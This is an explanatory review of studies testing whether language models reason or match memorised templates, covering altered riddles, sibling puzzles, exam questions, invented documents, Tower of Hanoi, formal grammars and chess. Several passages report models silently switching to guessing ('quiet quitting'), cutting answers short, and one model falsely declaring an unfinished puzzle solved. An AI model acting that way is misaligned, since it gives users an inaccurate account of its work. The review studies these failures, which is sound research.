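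| | Genuine riddles answered correctly | Literal questions answered correctly | Genuine riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | Not tested |

People found the literal questions much easier than the genuine riddles, so difficulty can't explain why the models scored lower on them. But the 34-point gap between the two columns probably overstates the problem, because recall must have raised the models' scores on the riddles. Comparing models and people on the literal questions alone is more informative, and there the models were about 30 points behind. The models answered half of these questions as if they contained a trick, compared with 12%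 for people. Of the models' wrong answers, 91% involved an unnecessary trick.

The recall check suggests that memory contributed to the errors. Models that could complete more of the riddles also solved more of them, but stronger models may simply be better at both. The results for individual riddles are stronger evidence. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered version. With each standard deviation increase in closeness, the odds of a right answer to the altered version fell by about a quarter, which would lower a 50% chance to 43%.

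That effect is modest, and a model can memorize a riddle without giving the riddle's answer to a different question. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it got 86% of the literal questions right, compared with 35% for Opus.

One could defend the models by saying that the questions are misleading. In one, five people each take an egg from a basket of six, and the reader has to explain how one egg can still be there. People rarely ask how something so obvious is possible, so a reader may suspect a catch. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related argument, that it makes statistical sense to look for a trick because nearly all text that looks like a riddle contains one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs one. Most people read the same wording literally, which supports this reply. The graders also accepted some trick answers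 that happened to work, which partly addresses the complaint that the questions are misleading. The comparison slightly favours people, though, since each person saw both kinds of question in one session and each model saw every question in isolation.

These models very likely have the procedure they needed, which in the egg question is subtracting five from six. They seem to have used the wrong strategy because of the form of the question. That is template matching, so the models were fitting when they made these errors, but the errors don't show that fitting is all they can do. A one-sentence explanation also leaves little room to notice a mistake. The team did not repeat the test with extended reasoning or with the same questions in plain words, either of which would have shown more directly whether the models could solve them.

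### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Suppose Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too, but it is easy to repeat the four from the question. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of models on this problem with different numbers of brothers and sisters.

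Most models got fewer than 40% of their attempts right, and many never succeeded. The best averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. Accuracy varied widely between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers.

The team also asked easier questions about the same family. The models did well when asked how many girls there are in total, which requires the same sum, so they could count Alice as a girl and add one. But none of the easier questions requires taking the brother's point of view, and the models may have been unable to do that. However, when the better models answered correctly, their written working was also correct, so they seem to have had a suitable procedure that they didn't use every time.

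The swings may look more dramatic than they are, because Nezhurina and colleagues used a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most probable next token. A slight preference for one answer can then make the model right or wrong on almost every attempt. They report that other settings gave the same overall pattern.

Half-siblings could make the original question ambiguous, so the team wrote a version about friends. It gives the numbers of Alice's male and female friends, and states that all these people are friends with each other and with nobody else. The female friends of any male friend are therefore Alice and all of her female friends. The swings persisted, so unusual families can't explain them.

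Reasoning models did better on average, but the accuracy of most still varied widely between versions of a problem. On the friends problem, DeepSeek-R1 got 59% right and o1-mini 53%. One smaller model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, got 0.3% right, although it scored 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less on this problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

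Nezhurina and colleagues argue that changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change its difficulty. That seems right for the problem about Alice's family, but less so for a harder one about two groups of colleagues, in which a woman named Matilda belongs to both Alice's group and Bob's. OpenAI's o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when Alice had one female colleague and less than 10% of the time when she had six. If Alice has only one female colleague, that colleague must be Matilda, but if she has six, it is easier to miss that Matilda is already among them and count her again. The drop may therefore partly reflect a harder problem.

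The original problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved nearly every version of it, including one with Bob in Alice's place. But it did badly when the problem mentioned both Alice and Bob as brother and sister. The team suspected that the model had trained on the original. To see whether such training could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most versions, but it also failed on the problem with both Alice and Bob.

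This shows that a model can learn a template for one problem without learning to solve a similar one, but it doesn't show that Claude had learned such a template. A month is also a short time for a newly published problem to get into a model's training data.

### When the right option is missing

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made familiar answers useless by replacing the right option in multiple-choice exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. They used more than 13,000 questions from MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects, and 950 from a private set of university entrance questions. They did not prompt the models to write out their steps.

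In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same change to medical exam questions but asked for written steps. The table gives the percentage of right answers in each test, using the English version of MMLU.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, right option removed | Medical, original | Medical, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 (a smaller version) | 60 (a smaller version) | 93 | 84 |
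| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 96 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 88 | 62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not tested | Not tested | 81 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | Not tested | Not tested |

On average, the models in the first study lost 57% of their original accuracy on the public questions and 50% on the private ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% accuracy is far below the 25% that random guessing would give with four options. It must have been avoiding the new option, probably because "none of the others" is rarely right in real exams. That is a pattern learned from training, so these errors do show fitting.

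*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models compare the options and choose the one that seems least wrong. Such a model could do well when the right option is present and fail when it is missing, even if it had never seen the question before. That pattern therefore doesn't show that the model had recalled its answers to the original questions.

Removing the right option also makes many questions harder. In the original, a solver that recognises the right answer can ignore the other options, but in the altered version it has to reject every remaining option. If it judges each of three wrong options correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject all three only $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the time. This added difficulty can explain a loss of that size without recall, but it doesn't fully explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's collapse.

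Mathematics is a useful comparison because a solver can often calculate the answer and then see that it isn't listed. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU questions and found that accuracy typically fell by 30–50% when "None of the above" was right. The drop was 14.6% in mathematics and 48.1% in business ethics. We would expect this gap if much of the loss came from having to eliminate options. In ethics, it may also be reasonable to choose the best of several imperfect options, since exam questions often ask for that.

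Removing the right option doesn't remove the need for memory either. Nwadike and colleagues point out that the answer to some MMLU questions is the name of a logical fallacy, which even a person couldn't work out without having learned the term. Rejecting the three other names also requires remembering what they mean.

The medical study also raises doubts about the quality of the altered questions. A clinician checked each of Bedi and colleagues' 100 questions, and only 68 passed. Sánchez Salido and colleagues changed their questions automatically and removed only those whose options would have clashed with the new wording. If many of the remaining questions had a second defensible answer, some answers marked wrong may have been right. The clinician's check makes the medical drops more credible, although 68 questions is a small sample and DeepSeek-R1's drop was only six questions.

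Bedi and colleagues argue that accuracy shouldn't change if a model truly reasons, because the clinical reasoning stays the same. But the task does change. In their published example, the right answer was to reassure the patient. With that option gone, a solver has to be confident enough to reject every action offered. Doctors might find this harder too, but neither team tested people. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, it remains unclear whether the models lack reasoning skills or can't apply them reliably.

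The larger drop on public questions is some evidence of contamination. The 2025 paper also claimed that accuracy fell more in the questions' original language than in translation, which would be another sign of exposure, but its own averages show a slightly larger drop in translation. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a summary of the later journal version, the same researchers call the differences between languages minimal and suggest that question difficulty affects accuracy more than exposure does.

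### Real and invented documents

*MemoReason* tests the effect of familiarity more directly, by changing the facts in a document while keeping the question the same. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. Every article also has ten invented versions with new names, dates and numbers. Rules keep each version consistent, so that parts still add up to totals and events stay in order.

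In one invented document, a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and a council is formed in 1949. Asked how many years passed between the two events, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. The passage seems to be a disguised history of France, where the corresponding gap, from 1944 to 1958, is 14 years. If so, the model neither calculated the gap correctly nor repeated the figure for France.

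On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions. Yet their wrong answers rarely matched the real-world answers, at a reported rate of 1.0% to 3.2%.

That rate is probably too low as a share of the errors, because it appears to be an average over all questions, with a zero for every question the model never got wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 1.0% on look-up questions with 41 wrong answers, but a single match out of 41 would be 2.4%. Still, the published figures imply that fewer than a fifth of any model's wrong answers to the reasoning questions could have been real-world facts, so direct recall was not the main cause of the errors.

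The look-up questions suggest another cause. The document states their answers outright, so they involve almost no reasoning, yet scores on them also fell, by 1.9 to 9.3 points. A model can remember facts about a famous topic as well as read them, but it can only read invented ones. Invented names may also be harder to keep apart. Either way, the change made the task slightly harder even without any reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, lost 7.0 points on both kinds of question, so there is no sign that unfamiliar facts harmed its reasoning in particular. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions and 3.1 on look-ups, so such an effect is more plausible there.

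Most models were slightly less accurate on documents that mixed real and invented facts than on fully invented ones. As the developers replaced more of the names and numbers, the accuracy of six of seven models was lowest with 50% to 80% replaced, then recovered by less than a point. A partly true document may lead a model to recall facts that conflict with the rest of the document. But in the one model the developers checked, the frequency of a document's names in the training data did not clearly predict the drop.

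These losses are small compared with those in the riddle test. Across all question types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real documents and 92.3% on the invented ones. A model that relied on remembered facts would have lost far more, so Sonnet must have been able to use most of the new information, including for sums and inferences, though a little less reliably than familiar facts. Writing out more reasoning does not seem to remove this difference. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real documents and by 12.6 points on those about invented ones.

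## Do models keep solving problems that are longer or rarer?

The tests so far altered familiar problems. Researchers can also keep a problem's rules fixed and make it longer, or apply the rules to situations that rarely arise. A general procedure should keep working, because it depends only on the rules. Recall and templates should fail more often as similar training examples become scarcer.

Even a solver that knows how to carry will get a larger share of long sums wrong if it sometimes makes a mistake in a step. So both views predict lower accuracy on longer problems, and the useful evidence is in how the models fail.

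Nouha Dziri and colleagues ran an influential early test in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 larger and larger multiplications, and looked for surface patterns that could produce partly correct answers. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the whole multiplication. They suggested that transformers have trouble computing anything made of many smaller steps, and showed how errors build up when each step feeds into the next. Their suggestion about transformers looks less convincing now, given Merrill and Sabharwal's result about written steps, but the build-up of errors is still central to the dispute.

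### Four puzzles that grow

In June 2025, several of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic published a larger test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves.
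- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver restacks blocks one at a time, as in Kambhampati's planning tests.

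The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. It also compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model of the same design, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both scored close to zero. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but solved almost nothing with eight (255 moves).

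The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they began to fail. They then wrote less, although most of their token allowance was unused. When the prompt included the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

The number of moves did not explain which puzzles were hard. Some models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit the view that models depend on precedents. A simpler explanation is that a solver that knows the rule for Tower of Hanoi can find each move without search, but must look ahead at every step in River Crossing.

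### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, Lawsen's (2025) *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days and was written mostly by Claude Opus. It argued that the puzzles had tested the ability to produce long outputs more than the ability to reason. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room to write out a solution for at most 12 disks. The models failed well before that, but Lawsen proposed that they were deliberately cutting long answers short. In someone else's replication, one model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

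In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models usually went wrong long before the end. With eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. This is a good answer because if a model merely stopped early, the moves it did list would be correct.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did very well, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could write it from memory. A correct program is therefore poor evidence that the model could have worked out the method itself or could follow it step by step.

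Lawsen's strongest point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat seats three, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. They now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and reply that most of the models had already failed at three pairs.

Lawsen wrote that the models scored zero for correctly recognising unsolvable puzzles, but gave no count of how often they did so. More recent evidence suggests that whether a model recognises an impossible problem depends on what it is asked. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of them impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. When asked for a full set of results, Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams. On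 a new set of designs, it rejected every impossible one when asked only whether the design was feasible. The newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs even when asked for full results. So a model that tries to answer an impossible puzzle may still be able to tell that it is impossible.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the River Crossing test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a two-seat boat, the size at which the models in Apple's study had failed. With a four-seat boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. These puzzles have a simple solution, in which one pair stays in the boat and fetches the others one pair at a time, but the model still had to make 197 crossings without a mistake. It did badly with four or five pairs and a three-seat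 boat, where solutions are short but few sequences of moves work.

These puzzle results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The models of 2026 can sustain much longer mathematical arguments, such as the proof about matrix multiplication, so the puzzle sizes at which the older models failed are a poor guide to current limits.

### How small slips add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the other moves, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes a solution of $T$ moves with probability $p^T$. Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time on each move completes

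$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36,$$

or about 36% of the puzzles. The table gives the share of complete solutions for other sizes.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 12 disks (4,095 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

A model with 99.9% accuracy per move solves nearly every puzzle with five disks but almost none with 12, without any change in how it works. Plotted against the number of disks, its scores seem to collapse suddenly. Small improvements in accuracy also have large effects. Raising accuracy per move from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of moves a model has an even chance of completing without error from 69 to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this argument more generally, but adds that real models'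 accuracy changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct their mistakes.

Apple's results do not fit a constant error rate per move well. At a constant rate, each extra disk should roughly square the success rate, because it roughly doubles the number of moves. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 95% of the puzzles with five disks, it should have solved about 90% with six, 81% with seven and 66% with eight. It solved almost none with eight, so it must have made more errors per move as the puzzles grew.

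That could still happen without a change of method. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, start from the fact that each step of a task like this depends on only a few tokens. They assume that a model also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, that these small errors add up as the text gets longer, and that the model picks a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When there are two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

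$$1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With $r = 1/40{,}000$, accuracy is 98% at length 100, 63% at length 200 and 22% at length 400. If slips instead occurred at a constant rate that gave 98% at length 100, accuracy would still be about 93% at length 400. So accumulating noise can produce near-perfect scores up to some length and then a steep fall.

Raju and Netrapalli checked the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In one task, the models wrote out the first part of the solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The prompt gave the rule for every move, and the disks had shuffled labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed much as it had in Apple's test, and the formula fitted the curve. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that noise caused the collapse, since the prompt had left the models nothing to work out.

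A good fit is limited evidence, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth declines. Another experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to rewrite long multiplications as polynomials, which labels every digit with its place in the number. Its accuracy rose above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. We would expect this if the model makes errors because it loses track of which digit is which. But the prompt also prescribed a method, which may account for some of the gain.

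### Telling slips from a change of method

The two explanations predict different errors. A model that slips should go wrong in different places on different attempts, then keep following the right method from the mistaken position. If it starts from a correct position halfway through a long solution, its next few moves should be about as good as in a short puzzle. A model that has switched to guessing should write less and stop following the rules in its working. Its accuracy may also rise and fall as the problems get longer, because different methods have different weaknesses.

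Apple's results contain some signs of a switch, including the shrinking chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, although the opening moves are no harder with 12. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output by making it always choose its most probable token. It then failed completely with eight disks, whereas it had solved 18% with the usual randomness. This rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause of the collapse, but not slips of the kind that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which come from noise inside the model's computation.

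Raju and Netrapalli found that their curve failed completely on only one task, ordinary addition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer, and no version of the curve fitted it. When the prompt made the model split the numbers into digits and follow one fixed algorithm, the erratic pattern disappeared. They suggest that without this prompt, the model had used different methods for different lengths.

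Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran something close to the test with a fresh start. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time, each time from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Output limits can't explain that, and noise from a long list of earlier moves can't easily explain it either. But the task may have been harder in another way, because a solver that starts in the middle has to work out how much of the plan is already done. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and struggled with as few as four disks. Most of their moves were legal, but they kept returning to earlier positions. That looks more like losing track of the plan than making a mistake in carrying it out.

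A single failure can contain both kinds of error. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was given a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle whose shortest solution has 127 moves. It got the first 22 moves right. On move 23, when the smallest disk should have moved, it put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It then made 40 more moves, many of them illegal, and ended at move 63 with the claim that the puzzle was finished. The illegal move on its own could have been a slip, but the false claim shows that the model was no longer keeping track of the disks.

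### Giving up on made-up grammars

The best evidence of a switch to guessing comes from *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on formal grammars, or sets of rules for building strings of symbols. Suppose the rules are that S becomes A B, A becomes t43 and B becomes t51. Starting from S, this grammar generates "t43 t51" but not "t51 t43". The model is given a grammar and a string and has to determine whether the grammar generates that string. The team made 200 random grammars, the largest with nearly 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The test items are almost certainly not in any model's training data, though descriptions of the standard way to solve them may well be.

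OpenAI's o3 got 70.4% right, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%, while guessing would give 50%. The models did well on small grammars and short strings, but accuracy dropped quickly somewhere between five and 15 symbols. With the largest grammars, every model was at or below chance.

A solver that uses the standard method needs about eight times as many steps when the string doubles in length. The models' written working grew much more slowly, peaked at about a tenth of the token limit, and then shrank. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the GPT-4.1 models' working as either trying to apply the rules or guessing from surface features. Guessing became the more common approach at about the string length where the working began to shrink. In one case, a model correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

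Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only the final yes or no can't tell that it has happened. OpenAI does not reveal the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the team inferred the switch in those models from their falling token counts.

These results support part of each view. The models had a sound procedure and sometimes completed it, but on longer strings they relied on superficial cues. Some of the guessing was unavoidable. With 500 rules and 50 symbols, the standard method can take $500 \times 50^3$ steps, or 62.5 million. Even the theoretical minimum that Petty and colleagues cite is roughly 390,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, which is six times the number of tokens Apple allowed. But the models stopped working through the procedure much earlier than they had to, with about nine-tenths of their token allowance left.

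The paper came out in July 2026 but ran this test on OpenAI's models in April and May 2025, so it can't show whether current models persist for longer.

### Chess positions without precedents

A problem can be short and still be unlike anything in the training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, graded chess positions by how many precedents they probably have. The rules are the same in every position, and a chess program can judge the quality of any move. The team used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

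- well-known opening positions, which each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- positions after ten random legal moves by each side, none of them in the database
- positions with the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which would almost never arise in a real game.

The table shows how often OpenAI's models proposed an illegal move, in per cent.

| Model | Well-known openings | After random moves | Pieces on random squares |
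|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate thinking | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |

When the models did little reasoning, they did worse as the positions became less familiar, and GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-4o on the least familiar boards. Move quality followed the same pattern. But random boards may be harder to play well, and Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on them. The team therefore relies mainly on illegal moves, arguing that someone who knows the rules may need longer on an unfamiliar board but shouldn't break the rules more often.

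However, the player to move was in check on 54% of the random boards, compared with 0.4% of the openings and 3.4% of the positions after random moves. A player in check must deal with the attack on the king at once, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. With moderate thinking, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards with a check and 0.9% of those without one, or about two boards out of 230. So when the king was safe, it almost always followed the rules, even on strange boards.

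Overlooking a check is still a failure to apply a rule. Even when there was no check, every model made illegal moves more often on random boards than after random moves. GPT-4o's rate was 32.7% after random moves and 51.7% on random boards. So unfamiliarity mattered, but less than the table suggests.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that extra thinking mainly helps a model use what it remembers, because each token helped less in unfamiliar positions. With moderate thinking, GPT-5's average move worsened its position 77% less in the openings, using about 3,400 tokens, and 65% less on the random boards, using about 17,000. That is an improvement of 22.5% per thousand tokens in the openings and 3.8% on the random boards. Most of this gap comes from the larger number of tokens used on the random boards, and any solver would need longer on a harder position. Thinking also raised GPT-5's share of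 legal moves on the random boards from 35% to 88%. Better recall probably doesn't explain this, since there were hardly any similar positions to recall.

The team tested two newer models in March 2026, but only at their lowest thinking settings. On the random boards, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves 51.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 72% of the time. Claude's figure is inflated because the model often started to reason in its answer instead of giving a move straight away, and it hit a 1,024-token limit in 200 of the 500 random positions. Without those cases, its rate was 54.3%. These figures show how models play strange positions with little thinking. GPT-5's result with moderate thinking, from autumn 2025, is a better guide to what a reasoning model can do. GPT-6 Astra's later score on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that current models may cope better with unfamiliar boards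 too.

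## What do models learn when their training data are known?

Most of the tests so far rely on a guess about what was in the model's training data. Pleiss and colleagues could check whether a chess position was in a database of master games, but not whether GPT-5 was trained on it. Researchers can avoid the guess by training a model from scratch on data they made themselves. If they leave out every problem that takes more than 21 steps, a problem with 28 steps is certainly longer than any in the training data.

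The drawback is that such models are usually small and contain no information beyond what the researchers give them. Two well-known studies of this kind reached opposite conclusions about whether small models learn to reason or only appear to.

### Arithmetic problems longer than any in training

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a model trained on school arithmetic learns to reason or only memorises templates. They wrote a program to generate the problems, because GSM8K's 7,500 training problems are too few to train a model from scratch, and an existing model may already have been trained on near-copies of them.

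In one of the easier problems, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. After several more statements like these, the question is how many backpacks Central High has. To keep the arithmetic simple, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. Some statements are about another school and don't affect the answer.

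The training problems took at most 21 operations. Even if we ignore names and numbers, the problems with exactly 21 operations have at least 90 trillion solution templates. The model had roughly 100 million parameters, or one for about every 900,000 templates, so it could not have stored them all. Ye and colleagues also made sure that no test problem shared a template with a training problem. The table shows how often a 12-layer model got both the answer and every step right.

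| Operations needed | 21 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct solutions | 99.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 84.3% |

The model could solve problems longer than any in its training data, but its procedure became less reliable as the problems got longer. If it had made mistakes at a constant rate per operation, its accuracy would have fallen only from 99.5% at 21 operations to 99.2% at 32. The figures also slightly overstate its accuracy, because each is the best result from two training runs and two ways of generating the answer.

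The model also seemed to plan. The solutions in its training data included only the necessary quantities but never explained how to identify them, yet the model's own solutions almost never included an unnecessary step. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which quantities the answer depended on, using the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. The classifiers were right 99.6% of the time on problems with 21 operations and 95.5% of the time on problems with 32. When the team changed the question at the end of a problem, the model sometimes calculated quantities it didn't need. On the harder set of problems, the classifiers had wrongly marked about four in five of those quantities as necessary. This suggests that the model was using the information the classifiers detected, though the team did not alter that information to see whether the solutions changed.

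Adding layers helped more than adding parameters. On problems with 32 operations, a 20-layer model got 87.4% right, while a four-layer model with about twice as many parameters got 27.3%. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model needs the layers to trace the question back through several links before it starts to write.

### Letter puzzles with a missing combination

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on two operations on short strings of letters. F1 shifts each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. If the problem is to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

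Two operations can make four ordered pairs. The team trained models on some of the pairs and tested them on another.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models carried out the first operation correctly but then applied the wrong second one. For example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2. Even the 0.01% was probably luck, because F1 and F2 have the same effect on 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%), such as ANAN.

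In the last two rows, the models used the order they had practised instead of the one in the question. Their answers were right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a test that checked only answers would have marked them all correct. When the team trained models with a third operation, which reverses the string, the order mattered, and accuracy on a swapped pair fell to zero.

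A model trained only on four-letter strings got none right when the strings had two, three, five or six letters. Models also failed on letters absent from the training questions, and did worse when Zhao and colleagues inserted an unknown symbol. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning imitates its training data and becomes "a brittle mirage" outside them.

### Why the two studies disagree

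| | Ye and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models trained from scratch | About 100 million parameters for the main model | 62,000 to 3 billion parameters |
| Variety in training | Trillions of possible solution templates | At most three pairs of operations in the tests above |
| Lengths in training | 1 to 21 operations | Often a single length |
| What was new in the test | Longer chains of familiar steps | A pair, length, letter or symbol missing from training |
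| Result | 84% to 96% right | Close to zero |

Model size explains little of the disagreement, since Zhao and colleagues trained models both smaller and larger than Ye's and found the same failures. The variety of the training data probably explains much more. In the first row of the letter table, F2 always followed F1 in training, so the rule "after F1, apply F2" fitted the data just as well as "apply whichever operation comes second". A person would choose the second rule because they know how instructions usually work, but a model trained only on these strings has no data that favor it. Similarly, if every training string has four letters, nothing in the data shows that length can vary.

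A rule that worked for only one length or one order of steps would have failed constantly on Ye's data, so learning the general procedure may have been the easiest way to fit so many different problems. The results also fit the theory of Nadgir and colleagues, in which a model can follow a new path if training has covered every edge on it. Ye's longer problems were mostly new paths made of edges that training had covered, whereas F1 after F1 was an edge missing from the training data.

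Some of Zhao's results support this explanation. Models handled new lengths better when the team grouped and cut the training text so that its effective length varied. Accuracy also rose quickly when the team added a tiny share of examples of the missing kind, about 0.015%. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, not real generalisation. But where only the pairing of operations was new, so few examples could hardly have taught the model both operations from scratch. It had probably already learned F1 as a reusable operation, and lacked evidence that F1 could follow F1.

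Zhao and colleagues explain their results by the distance between the training and test data. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

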